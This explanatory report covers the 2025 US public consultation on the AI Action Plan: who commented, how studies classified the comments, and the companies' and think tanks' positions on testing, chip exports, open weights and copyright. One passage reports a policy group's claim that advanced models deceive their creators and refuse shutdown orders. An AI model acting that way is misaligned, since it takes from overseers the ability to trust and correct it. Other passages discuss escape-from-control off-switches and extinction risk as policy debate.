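# The 2025 public consultation on America's AI Action Plan

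## What the government asked and who replied

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, sets out what the second Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting, and before the Plan was published it invited anyone to suggest what it should contain. Replies were due by 15 March 2025, and OSTP published 10,068 of them on 24 April. The largest AI companies wrote in, as did think tanks, universities, trade associations and civil rights groups. But more than nine in ten comments came from private individuals, and most of those were a few lines about copyright.

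### The order behind the Plan

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its stated policy is to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing" (Federal Register, 2025).

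The order gave three officials 180 days, until 22 July, to turn that sentence into a plan. They were the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks; and the national security adviser. When the comments came out, Michael Kratsios held the first post and was also director of OSTP. The three officials also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that hindered the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two of its own AI memoranda. This work to dismantle the old policy ran alongside the consultation and did not depend on it. OSTP chose to hold the consultation, which the order did not require.

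### The notice of 6 February

OSTP used a request for information (RFI), a government notice inviting the public to send views. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, ran the RFI from the National Science Foundation. The Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February (90 FR 9088) and is less than two pages long.

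There was no questionnaire. OSTP wanted to hear "the highest priority policy actions", preferably concrete ones, on any AI topic the respondent liked, and it offered about twenty examples:

- chips, data centers and energy use;
- model development, open source development, and the use of AI in business and government;
- explaining and assuring model outputs, cybersecurity, and data privacy;
- risks, regulation and governance, and technical and safety standards;
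- national defense, research, education and the workforce;
- competition, intellectual property, procurement, international collaboration and export controls.

Copyright, the subject that went on to fill most of the individual comments, comes under two words in this list, "intellectual property".

The government made clear in its request that it wanted fewer rules. It listed among the Plan's purposes keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and in the background section it blamed the Biden order for hampering them in this way. Respondents who wanted stricter rules could still argue for them under "risks, regulation and governance".

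Some of the terms in the list, and a few related ones, come up constantly in the replies. Export controls are legal limits on selling or sending goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and model weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Federal preemption means a national law or policy that overrides state laws on the same matter. It was a pressing issue because state legislators had introduced nearly 800 AI bills that year, according to a tracker cited in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. Whether it covers training AI models was unsettled in March 2025. The law firm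 Mintz noted in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* that numerous courts were considering the question and the Copyright Office was preparing a report on it. Many organisations also had views on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the federal body that tests AI models, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025.

Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, with a name on it. Each response also had to include a set statement approving it for publication and allowing the government to reuse its contents in the Plan "without attribution". The drafters could therefore take a proposal, or a whole sentence, without crediting anyone, so the lack of a credit in the Plan is no evidence that a submission went unused. Tracing a submission's influence means comparing texts or asking the drafters.

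### What the government owed the commenters

The government had very few obligations to those who replied. Federal agencies make binding rules through a procedure called notice-and-comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). A request for information (RFI) like this one normally comes earlier. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats RFIs in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* as a way to gather information before an agency pursues a specific proposal.

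The finished Plan is advisory and does not have the force of law, as the IAPP pointed out in *AI in every home*, its analysis of the comments and the Plan. The public also had no draft to comment on, which makes the comments' influence harder to measure than it is in rulemaking. In rulemaking, a researcher can compare the proposed rule with the final one and look for changes that match the comments. The public never saw an earlier version of the Plan, so nobody outside the government can tell which ideas were already in it before the comments arrived.

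OSTP committed only to taking comments "into consideration". Lynne Parker, then its principal deputy director, sounded warmer in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, saying she looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas". Neither she nor the notice promised to reply to commenters, and agencies commonly make no such promise. In its 2024 request for information on commercially available personal data, the White House budget office (OMB) warned that it would generally not respond to individual submissions. Commenters also couldn't sue on the basis of Executive Order 14179, because its final clause rules out any enforceable right.

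The stronger duty in rulemaking does not guarantee results, though. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court, but OSTP did not need such a record.

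### How many comments there were

Published counts of the comments differ. The IAPP reported that the Federal Register's website showed more than 8,700 on 18 March, though the public could not yet read them, and Mintz gave the figure as 8,755 later that month. On 24 April the White House announced that it had published "over 10,000", and the official NITRD page gives the number as 10,068. Neither the announcement nor the page explains the increase. NITRD removed duplicates, comments that did not respond to the request, and sensitive personal or proprietary material, but that would reduce the total. Duplicates did exist, since New America (2025), a think tank, marked its submission as sent both by email and through the government's comment website. The April announcement also described a seven-week comment period, but by the dates in the notice it lasted a little over five weeks.

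The request is document NSF_FRDOC_0001-3479 in docket NSF_FRDOC_0001, a general docket for National Science Foundation rules and notices. Both numbers appear at the top of comments filed through the website, such as the one from the AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development. Emailed comments may lack them.

NITRD planned to consider the comments again when it updated the government's strategy for AI research. Its separate request for views on that strategy drew 333 responses.

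### Who sent them

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, published the first breakdown five days after the release. It used AI to extract recommendations from the comments and put them in a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, around 93%. About 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, despite the requirement to give a name.

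That leaves 755 submissions from organisations. IFP picked out 721 as the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas and drew 4,784 recommendations from them. It gave figures for eight topics, and one recommendation could count under several:

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
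| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open source | 156 | 3% |

These figures count proposals, and a long submission from a large organisation could contain dozens. They show how much organisations wrote about each topic, which is not quite the same as how many cared about it.

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (June 2025), used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify every comment by type of sender and outlook on AI. The model could assign two of six outlooks to each comment. Accelerationists want speed and less regulation. Responsible AI advocates stress fairness and accountability, and open AI innovators want open models and shared data. Safety advocates worry most about long-term and catastrophic risks. Public interest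 AI advocates are concerned with rights, consent and public welfare, while national security hawks see AI as a strategic asset in a contest between countries. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka also read 45 submissions closely themselves.

The model sorted the comments, with some corrections by hand, into 16 from large technology firms, 249 from smaller ones (including venture capital investors) and 9,318 from "civil society". It discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

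The instructions to the model named the sixteen companies, so the 16 is not really a finding. "Civil society" is a much broader category than it sounds. It includes every private individual whose comment survived the filter, universities, rights groups, governments, big companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, and all trade associations, including those that lobby for the technology industry. If IFP's count of organisations is about right, only around 490 of the 9,318 can have come from organisations. It is a coincidence that 9,318 is close to IFP's count of 9,313 individuals.

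The outlook labels are even less reliable. Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time but on outlook only about 85% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo would have given roughly one comment in seven a different outlook. Even when they agree, two models can misread a comment in the same way. The instructions also settled some labels in advance. Any comment that stressed American leadership in an international race was to count as the work of a national security hawk, and the government had practically asked respondents to write in those terms in its notice.

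The responses are not representative of American opinion, although the paper calls them "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". People chose whether to write, and those with a grievance or a commercial interest had the most reason to. A poll draws a sample that also represents people who would not write in.

The close reading is the more reliable part of the study, and most of the study's conclusions about the split between industry and rights groups are based on it. But all 45 submissions selected for the close reading came from organisations.

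### What individuals wrote

IFP found that around 95% of individual submissions related to AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. It also found that over 90% were extremely short, negative in tone and without substantive proposals. The IAPP, too, found that nearly all individual comments raised copyright.

Carvão and colleagues describe one group of 463 comments to which the model could assign only a single outlook. The main theme of these comments is that AI companies built their products on stolen creative work. Many of the writers also dismiss AI as overhyped, or fear for jobs, the environment and national security. They ask for stronger legal protection and stricter regulation, and some want development to stop. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) instead used a statistical search for recurring topics, with compatible results. It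 found that individuals were worried about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with how to develop it.

Some of this was organised, or at least copied. In their study of 40 federal requests for comment on AI, Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, from an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment, but don't say which docket they came from. Both writers object to OpenAI and Google seeking "special carve outs in copyright law" and complain that AI companies took their work without consent or payment and now sell it back to the writers' own clients. In this consultation, over 400 filmmakers, actors, writers and musicians, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, made a similar case in an open letter submitted as a comment, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. They urged the administration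 not to roll back copyright protections and argued that the AI companies had plenty of money to pay for what they used.

One individual who doesn't fit the pattern is David Foster, who emailed several pages of proposals a week after the notice appeared. In *AI action plan commentary* (2025), he suggested widening fair use to let companies train on material at least ten years old. In exchange, medium and large businesses would have to disclose their training data, and there would be penalties for breaking the rules. He also made suggestions about nuclear power, student loans and the legal definition of open-source AI.

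How much weight the short comments deserve depends on what one thinks a consultation is for. IFP looked for policy ideas and found hardly any in them. The Harvard researchers excluded fewer than 5% of all comments, but one of those expressed a clear opinion without making a proposal, saying that AI had "no place in the future of America". Tran and colleagues, who studied the evidence that commenters cite, excluded everything under two pages, although the notice set only a maximum length. They also removed copied letters, partly because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

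## What the AI companies asked for

Most individuals sent a few lines, but the AI companies sent detailed proposals. OpenAI used all 15 pages the notice allowed, Google used 12 and Anthropic 10. All three wanted more electricity for data centers and faster government purchasing of AI, and presented their requests as ways to keep America's lead. They disagreed about testing, chip exports and the release of model weights. Several AI companies opposed the film, music and publishing industries on copyright.

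### OpenAI

OpenAI's vice president for global affairs sent the company's proposals on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI first asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. In return, companies that chose to take part would keep the Commerce Department informed about what their models could do and what risks they posed, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government would give participants secure places to test models, classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill on safety precautions for the largest models, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

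OpenAI argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws give China an advantage. But it conceded in a footnote that overriding them would take an act of Congress. The override was the main thing OpenAI wanted from this trade, and the White House could only recommend it.

On exports, OpenAI proposed changes to the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. A country would qualify by committing to use AI on "democratic" principles and by posing little risk of passing chips on. Only countries with a record of letting that happen would stay in the middle tier, while China and a few aligned states would get no chips. OpenAI also wanted to abolish the caps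 on how much computing power a country could buy. It reasoned that China would push its own AI on countries that need infrastructure, as it had with Huawei's equipment, unless American companies supplied them first.

For infrastructure, OpenAI proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, on the scale of the 1956 law that built the interstate highways, because new power lines can take ten years or more. Special economic zones would get faster permits and possibly exemptions from environmental review. The government would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. One proposal would have required AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute".

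OpenAI called federal use of AI "unacceptably low" and blamed slow approvals. It wrote that security clearance for a cloud product took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It suggested a faster track for suppliers that met certain criteria, including having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. That criterion would suit OpenAI better than a small firm that builds products on someone else's model.

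### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) had written a week earlier, on 6 March, and based its case on a forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It meant systems that are at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use a computer in every way a person can, work alone on a hard task for days or weeks, and run laboratory equipment remotely. As of December 2026, the early end of that range looks about right for mathematics and much software work, though "most disciplines" is harder to judge.

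If the forecast was right, the government had little time to find out what such models could do. Anthropic therefore asked it to keep AISI and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses AISI, develop tests for national security risks with the defense and intelligence agencies. Officials would need classified computing facilities to run these tests. Anthropic reported that its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the person asking was clearly malicious. Anthropic added that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities, so the result shows that its safeguards were weak, not that it could give an attacker useful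 help.

Anthropic also wanted better security at the AI companies. It proposed channels for sharing intelligence about threats, quicker security clearances, and new standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. Anyone who stole a frontier model would get the product of chips that export controls had kept out of their reach. Anthropic warned that such a theft "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". Carvão and colleagues misquote this as "collapse the export control regime", which makes the warning sound more drastic.

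The best-known number in Anthropic's submission is its target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would by then take about five gigawatts, that several companies would each be training one, and that running the finished models would need a lot more. It argued that without the power, American developers might move abroad, where foreign governments could steal or interfere with their models. The target was very ambitious, given that Google's submission cited a projection that AI data centers worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more between 2024 and 2026.

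Anthropic's plan for government adoption went further than OpenAI's. Anthropic asked officials to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. It also asked for the Census Bureau to survey people and businesses in more detail about how they use AI, and for the White House to study how AI might affect the tax base. OpenAI gave a section each to copyright and state laws, which Anthropic did not mention.

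### Google

Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, asked the administration to support a national approach to privacy and federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Unlike OpenAI, Google offered nothing in exchange. It argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow development and that frontier models are a matter for the federal government because they affect national security.

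Google described energy as the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure and asked for reform of permits and transmission, better-connected regional grids and public help with the financial risk of new generating technology. On research, it wanted faster funding, prize competitions for unsolved scientific problems, and easier access to computing power, data and models for scientists. It also asked for a stronger procedure for challenging patents, which the other submissions discussed here did not include. It cited a study that put the patent office's error rate for software at nearly 40%, and warned that foreign owners could use bad patents to block American AI companies.

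In its most contentious request, Google asked that each company be liable for the stage of development or use it controls, and wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer's newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that Google would then escape responsibility if someone used its model to create a new pathogen. (The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Google's argument is persuasive for ordinary products, since a hospital or bank knows far more than the developer about how it is using a model. It is less persuasive in the pathogen case, because the developer decides what the model learns and which requests it refuses.

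### Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Meta gave a copy of its submission to Platformer, which reported that most of it defended open-weight models. The company called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and opposed any export controls on them. Four months before the consultation, Meta had announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that it was offering its Llama models to American agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta also wanted the government to use open models for sensitive work, and it joined OpenAI and Google in asking for preemption of state laws, as Carvão and colleagues report.

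Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm often called a16z, spoke for startups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the government to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the building of models. They pointed out that many laws punish people who use a computer to commit fraud, but none dictates how to make one. They wanted the person who breaks the law to be liable, and opposed special requirements for developers based on "speculative fear". They argued that such requirements would hurt startups most, since some do not employ a lawyer. The firm wanted the federal government to govern the market for models and the states to police only harmful conduct within their borders. It also proposed a national institute to give startups and researchers computing power, data and testing tools.

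### Required or voluntary testing

The companies had some common ground on testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government in its *FMF Response* (2025) to keep testing models for national security risks. It favoured voluntary tests by government experts before and after release. It reasoned that only the government has the secret knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that good tests require.

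Anthropic supported mandatory testing only if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. In that case, it wrote, developers like itself "should be required" to test for those risks. It said the government should first build the capacity to gather that evidence. In their summary, Carvão and colleagues say Anthropic advocated mandatory evaluations, although they also quote the sentence that makes the requirement conditional on evidence.

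OpenAI wanted its partnership to be "purely voluntary and optional". Google, too, asked for voluntary evaluations, and it opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. It also wanted other countries to accept tests done by a developer's home government, so that companies would not have to repeat them in each market.

One argument for voluntary testing is that it was already happening. Anthropic had checked its own findings about Claude in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Another is that the science of testing was young, as the Forum stressed, so a legal duty might have locked in poor tests. But a company that expects bad results has the most reason to opt out. OpenAI proposed rewarding companies that took part, but the biggest reward, protection from state laws, depended on Congress.

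Anthropic's example of R1 supports giving the government its own testers, since American officials could download the model and test it without anyone's permission. It does little to support a legal testing requirement, which would have been hard to enforce against DeepSeek. The argument for a requirement rests on models that American companies keep on their own servers, because outsiders cannot examine those fully unless the company agrees.

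The companies may have chosen their words to suit the administration. OpenAI's submission used the word "safety" three times, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, though Platformer reported only one use. Platformer also counted one use in Google's submission and none in Meta's. Anthropic made its case almost entirely in terms of national security.

### How strict export controls should be

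Anthropic wanted tighter export controls than the Biden administration had left in place. Its first target was the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China within the existing limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the initial training of a model but excels at generating text. This makes it useful for developing models as well as running them, because developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

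Anthropic also asked for measures against chip smuggling. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold, though it did not name one and accepted that small orders serve legitimate business. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host a data center with more than 50,000 American chips, and it asked for more money for the Commerce Department's enforcement.

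Google asked for "balanced" export controls and complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Like Anthropic, it wanted a better-funded enforcement office, but it also wanted faster licensing. OpenAI's position was between the two. It wanted looser rules for friendly countries, but suggested that controls on China could expand to cover chips for large-scale reinforcement learning, which is close to what Anthropic wanted for the H20.

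The dispute was thus mainly about third countries. OpenAI and Google feared that American companies would lose customers under strict rules, and OpenAI warned that Chinese suppliers would win those customers. The best counterargument is that sales are hard to reverse, so if a chip reaches China through a friendly country, a stricter rule next year will not bring it back. This argument depends on evidence of smuggling, but Anthropic gave no estimate of how many chips were getting through. Google gave no figure for lost sales either, though it promised a fuller analysis by May. Google and Anthropic both had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Google rents out computing power around the world and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

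### Open weights as a strength or a risk

Meta argued that developers everywhere will build on whichever good models are free. If Washington restricted American ones, companies like DeepSeek would "set the AI standard on which the world builds", with authoritarian values built in. Carvão and colleagues quote IBM's argument that openness also improves safety, because when more people can examine a model, they are more likely to find and fix its flaws. Hugging Face (2025), which runs a popular site for sharing models, also supported openness.

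Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" without saying which. It did not call for a ban on open models, but its reasoning also applies to open models like Meta's. If stealing one frontier model would undo much of what chip controls achieve, so would publishing the weights of an equally capable model, and the developer could not take them back. Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention.

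Meta's best reply is that restrictions achieve little once a foreign rival gives away a model that is nearly as good. This was a serious point in March 2025, because R1 was free and OpenAI itself rated it "at best on par with several US models". The reply fails for a model well ahead of anything available in China, which is the case that most worries Anthropic. OpenAI declined to choose between open and closed models, calling it a "false choice", and wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should not hold back the spread of American models.

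Carvão and colleagues also list Amazon among the companies that saw openness as a danger, but the line they quote in support is about using AI for cyber defense and does not concern open models.

The companies were still divided along similar lines in 2026. In August, Fortune's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg was again promoting open models as a way to compete with China. Microsoft (2026) published a letter the same month arguing that America's leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on one frontier model. The signatories of NVIDIA's joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, include Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

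### The dispute over training data

Copyright was the only subject on which the companies faced organised opposition from another industry. OpenAI argued that training is fair use because models learn patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public. It also argued that Chinese developers will use copyrighted material whatever the law says, and that more data makes better models. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies lose fair use while their Chinese rivals have "unfettered access" to data.

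Its requests were milder than this suggests. It wanted the government to resist stricter copyright rules abroad, monitor how much data American companies could get, open up more government data, and weigh in on court cases where necessary. Google asked for copyright rules that preserve fair use and "text-and-data mining exceptions", legal permissions to copy works for computer analysis. These would spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with copyright owners. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted the administration to clarify that existing law protects training. Meta made the boldest request, asking President Trump to declare training fair use by executive order, Platformer reported, though the courts decide what the Copyright Act permits.

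More than 400 film and music figures replied in an open letter submitted as a comment. According to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*, they argued that their industry supports 2.3 million people, pays $229 billion a year in wages and gives America influence abroad. They wrote that AI companies should negotiate licences, as other industries do, and warned that unlicensed AI training also threatened writers, scientists, architects and all others who produce knowledge for a living. CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter* reported that the signatories accused OpenAI and Google of recommending the removal of "all legal protections" for copyright in AI training, but neither company had asked for that.

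The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,200 American publishers, asked the government in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) to leave copyright law as it was and let the courts apply it. The Alliance counted over 100 publicly reported licensing deals between AI developers and owners of text, film, photographs and music, and took them as proof that a licensing market could work. It wanted developers to disclose more about what they train on, because a publisher cannot charge for a use it does not know about. It also cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a federal court in Delaware ruled in February 2025 that training a directly competing product on protected legal material was not fair use. That case did not involve generative AI, so it left open whether training generative models on protected material is fair use.

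The Alliance replied that the companies were using Chinese infringement to justify American infringement. It argued that American strength in technology and culture had developed under strong intellectual property law, and that AI companies need that law themselves. It pointed to OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had complained in its submission that China's rulers treat violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw".

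OpenAI's argument is weak where it treats having to pay for data as having no data. Companies that lost fair use could still buy licences, and Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that paying would immediately lose the race. Platformer's author also hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI. The companies have a better argument, which is that the data has too many owners. A hundred deals with large publishers and studios would not cover the millions of people who wrote the rest of the web, and no developer could negotiate with each of them. Small developers would struggle to afford even the large deals. These are reasons to worry about cost and delay, but they fall well short of showing that China would win.

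Both sides disliked the European Union's system, which lets developers mine published works unless the owner opts out. Britain was considering a similar one. OpenAI objected that opt-outs make the supply of data smaller and less predictable. The Alliance objected that developers ignore opt-out signals, small publishers cannot police them, and owners have to act to keep a right that ought to be automatic.

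The Association of American Publishers sided with the creators, asking the administration to reject wider fair use and to condemn training on books from pirate sites, Publishers Weekly reported. The White House remained closer to the companies on the main question. In legislative recommendations of March 2026, it repeated its view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, according to the Recording Academy, the musicians' body that awards the Grammys.

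## What think tanks, safety groups and rights groups asked for

The companies wrote mainly about what they needed to build and sell AI, while groups outside the industry wrote more about what could go wrong. Several Washington think tanks worried about stolen models and smuggled chips, and safety groups warned that people could lose control of AI. Rights groups wrote about faulty systems that cut off people's benefits or wrongly flag them to the police.

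### Faster permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress (2025), which later built the searchable database of comments, proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of AI chips that use at least five gigawatts. The government would choose places where building is easy, such as federal land, retired coal sites and areas with existing nuclear power. It would speed up environmental permits there, help finance new kinds of power plant and, as OpenAI also suggested, use the Defense Production Act to get turbines and transformers sooner. In return, companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign governments.

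The institute saw weak security as a market failure. A developer may know that China could steal its models, but if it spends heavily on protection, it falls behind rivals that don't. A requirement that applies to everyone in the zone removes that disadvantage. The institute pointed to a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, on which "Security Level 4" means being able to withstand routine attacks from the most capable states. No AI training data center had reached that level, so the institute wanted the Defense Department to build one as a pilot. Companies could still avoid the security rules by building outside the zone, so the plan would work only if faster permits were worth more to them than the cost of security.

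In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, also paired faster construction with stricter security. They called this approach "promote and protect" and criticised the European Union's rules as well-intentioned but too burdensome. One of their more specific proposals was better screening by companies that make DNA to order and by cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Someone who gets instructions for a dangerous virus from an AI model, even one that anybody can download, still has to obtain the material, and a supplier that checks its orders can refuse.

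### Closing the smuggling loophole

Anthropic had asked the government to lower the number of chips a foreign buyer could order without a review. The Institute for Progress pointed out that a smuggler could get around the limit by using shell companies. Setting up 60 of them and ordering 1,700 Nvidia H100s for each would yield about 100,000 chips, as many as in the largest data centers then under construction.

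The institute proposed "conditional" controls rather than just a lower limit, because it accepted that broad bans drive customers to foreign suppliers and encourage manufacturers to design products without American parts. In countries suspected of being smuggling hubs, the automatic allowance would fall sharply, but buyers could still get up to 1,700 chips if the chips had features such as location tracking. Honest customers could then keep buying, and Nvidia would have a commercial reason to add the features.

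The institute also agreed with Anthropic about restricting the H20. It explained that the chip is so good at generating text because the speed of generation depends heavily on how fast a chip can read from memory. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the more restricted H100 and 1.6 for the best Chinese chip. The institute suggested controlling any data center chip whose built-in high-bandwidth memory exceeds 2 terabytes a second.

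The institute's evidence of smuggling included one shipment worth almost double the Commerce Department's budget for enforcing export controls. That comparison is better evidence that the budget was small than that many chips were reaching China. To help enforce the controls with so little money, the institute proposed charging fees for some licences and paying informants rewards out of the fines.

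CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wanted a task force under the Director of National Intelligence to monitor technology transfers to China, including legal ones. It asked the government to coordinate export controls with allies and to evaluate rigorously whether the controls were working.

### What government testers should look for

The think tanks wanted the government to understand AI better, but they had different ideas about where to start. The Institute for Progress wanted the White House to give AISI a clear national security mission. AISI's staff would examine American and foreign models, including unreleased ones, forecast their implications for national security, and report regularly to the officials in charge. They would also help set the technical limits in export controls. Without that mission, the think tank expected AISI to turn gradually to writing general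 guidelines like the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted more of that work. CDT (2025) asked NIST to build on the framework and to give privacy violations, discrimination and systems that don't work as much attention as chemical and biological weapons. It pointed out that the many ways to measure whether a system is fair or safe can lead to different conclusions, which a small business buying an AI tool can't sort out alone.

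To learn from failures after release, Georgetown's CSET also proposed programs for reporting AI incidents across the federal government and in high-risk private uses, along with protection for whistleblowers. In a separate text, CSET described how the government could set up a common data format, a website for submissions and procedures for follow-up investigations. Agencies experienced in managing risk, such as the aviation regulator, would test these before reporting became compulsory. The trial makes sense because, as CSET acknowledged, an AI incident is hard to define.

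Stanford HAI (2025), an AI institute at Stanford University, and two other Stanford centers jointly put open innovation first among four priorities. They also asked for more scientific research, more technical expertise in government, and evidence-based policy, which they said would protect Americans "without stifling innovation".

### Losing control of AI

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) that existing advanced models give wrong answers, deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and that AI is increasingly willing to coach terrorists on cyberattacks and new biological weapons. It expected that AI would eventually direct most American weapons, the power grid and communications. It warned that even a moderate failure could then cut people off from essential services, and that a total loss of control could kill millions.

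The Center for AI Policy mainly asked for outside experts to audit advanced AI for national security risks, so that security agencies would know what the models could do. Independent testing of this kind already existed on a small scale. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the nonprofit's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, usually before release. But METR ran these tests in partnership with the developers, who could decline, whereas the center wanted audits to be required. The word "mandatory" is not in the center's executive summary, but it is in the title of its press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025).

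The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised a well-known open letter on AI in 2023. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) asks for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. Every other advanced system would need an off-switch that halted it automatically if it behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart the system. For the most capable systems, FLI wanted a dead-man's switch, which shuts a machine down unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue.

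FLI did not say who would decide that an unfinished system might escape control, or what test they would use. An automatic off-switch also works only if something detects the dangerous behaviour first, and anyone who downloads a model can delete a switch that is only software. To prevent this, FLI proposed putting controls in the hardware. Chips in large clusters would stop working if authorised servers did not regularly renew their licences, or if the chips detected that they were outside an approved area.

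The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told the administration that AI threatens humanity's existence. The summary of its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists more government capacity, American technological leadership, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI presented these as good policy regardless of the reader's view of extinction risk.

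MIRI's researchers were much blunter in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025. They considered four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and judged that all but one carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In the exception, countries develop an "off switch" and then probably use it to halt frontier development for a long time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the switch as the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. It would stop the whole field, unlike the off-switch FLI proposed, which would stop one misbehaving system.

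### How the safety groups addressed a government that wanted dominance

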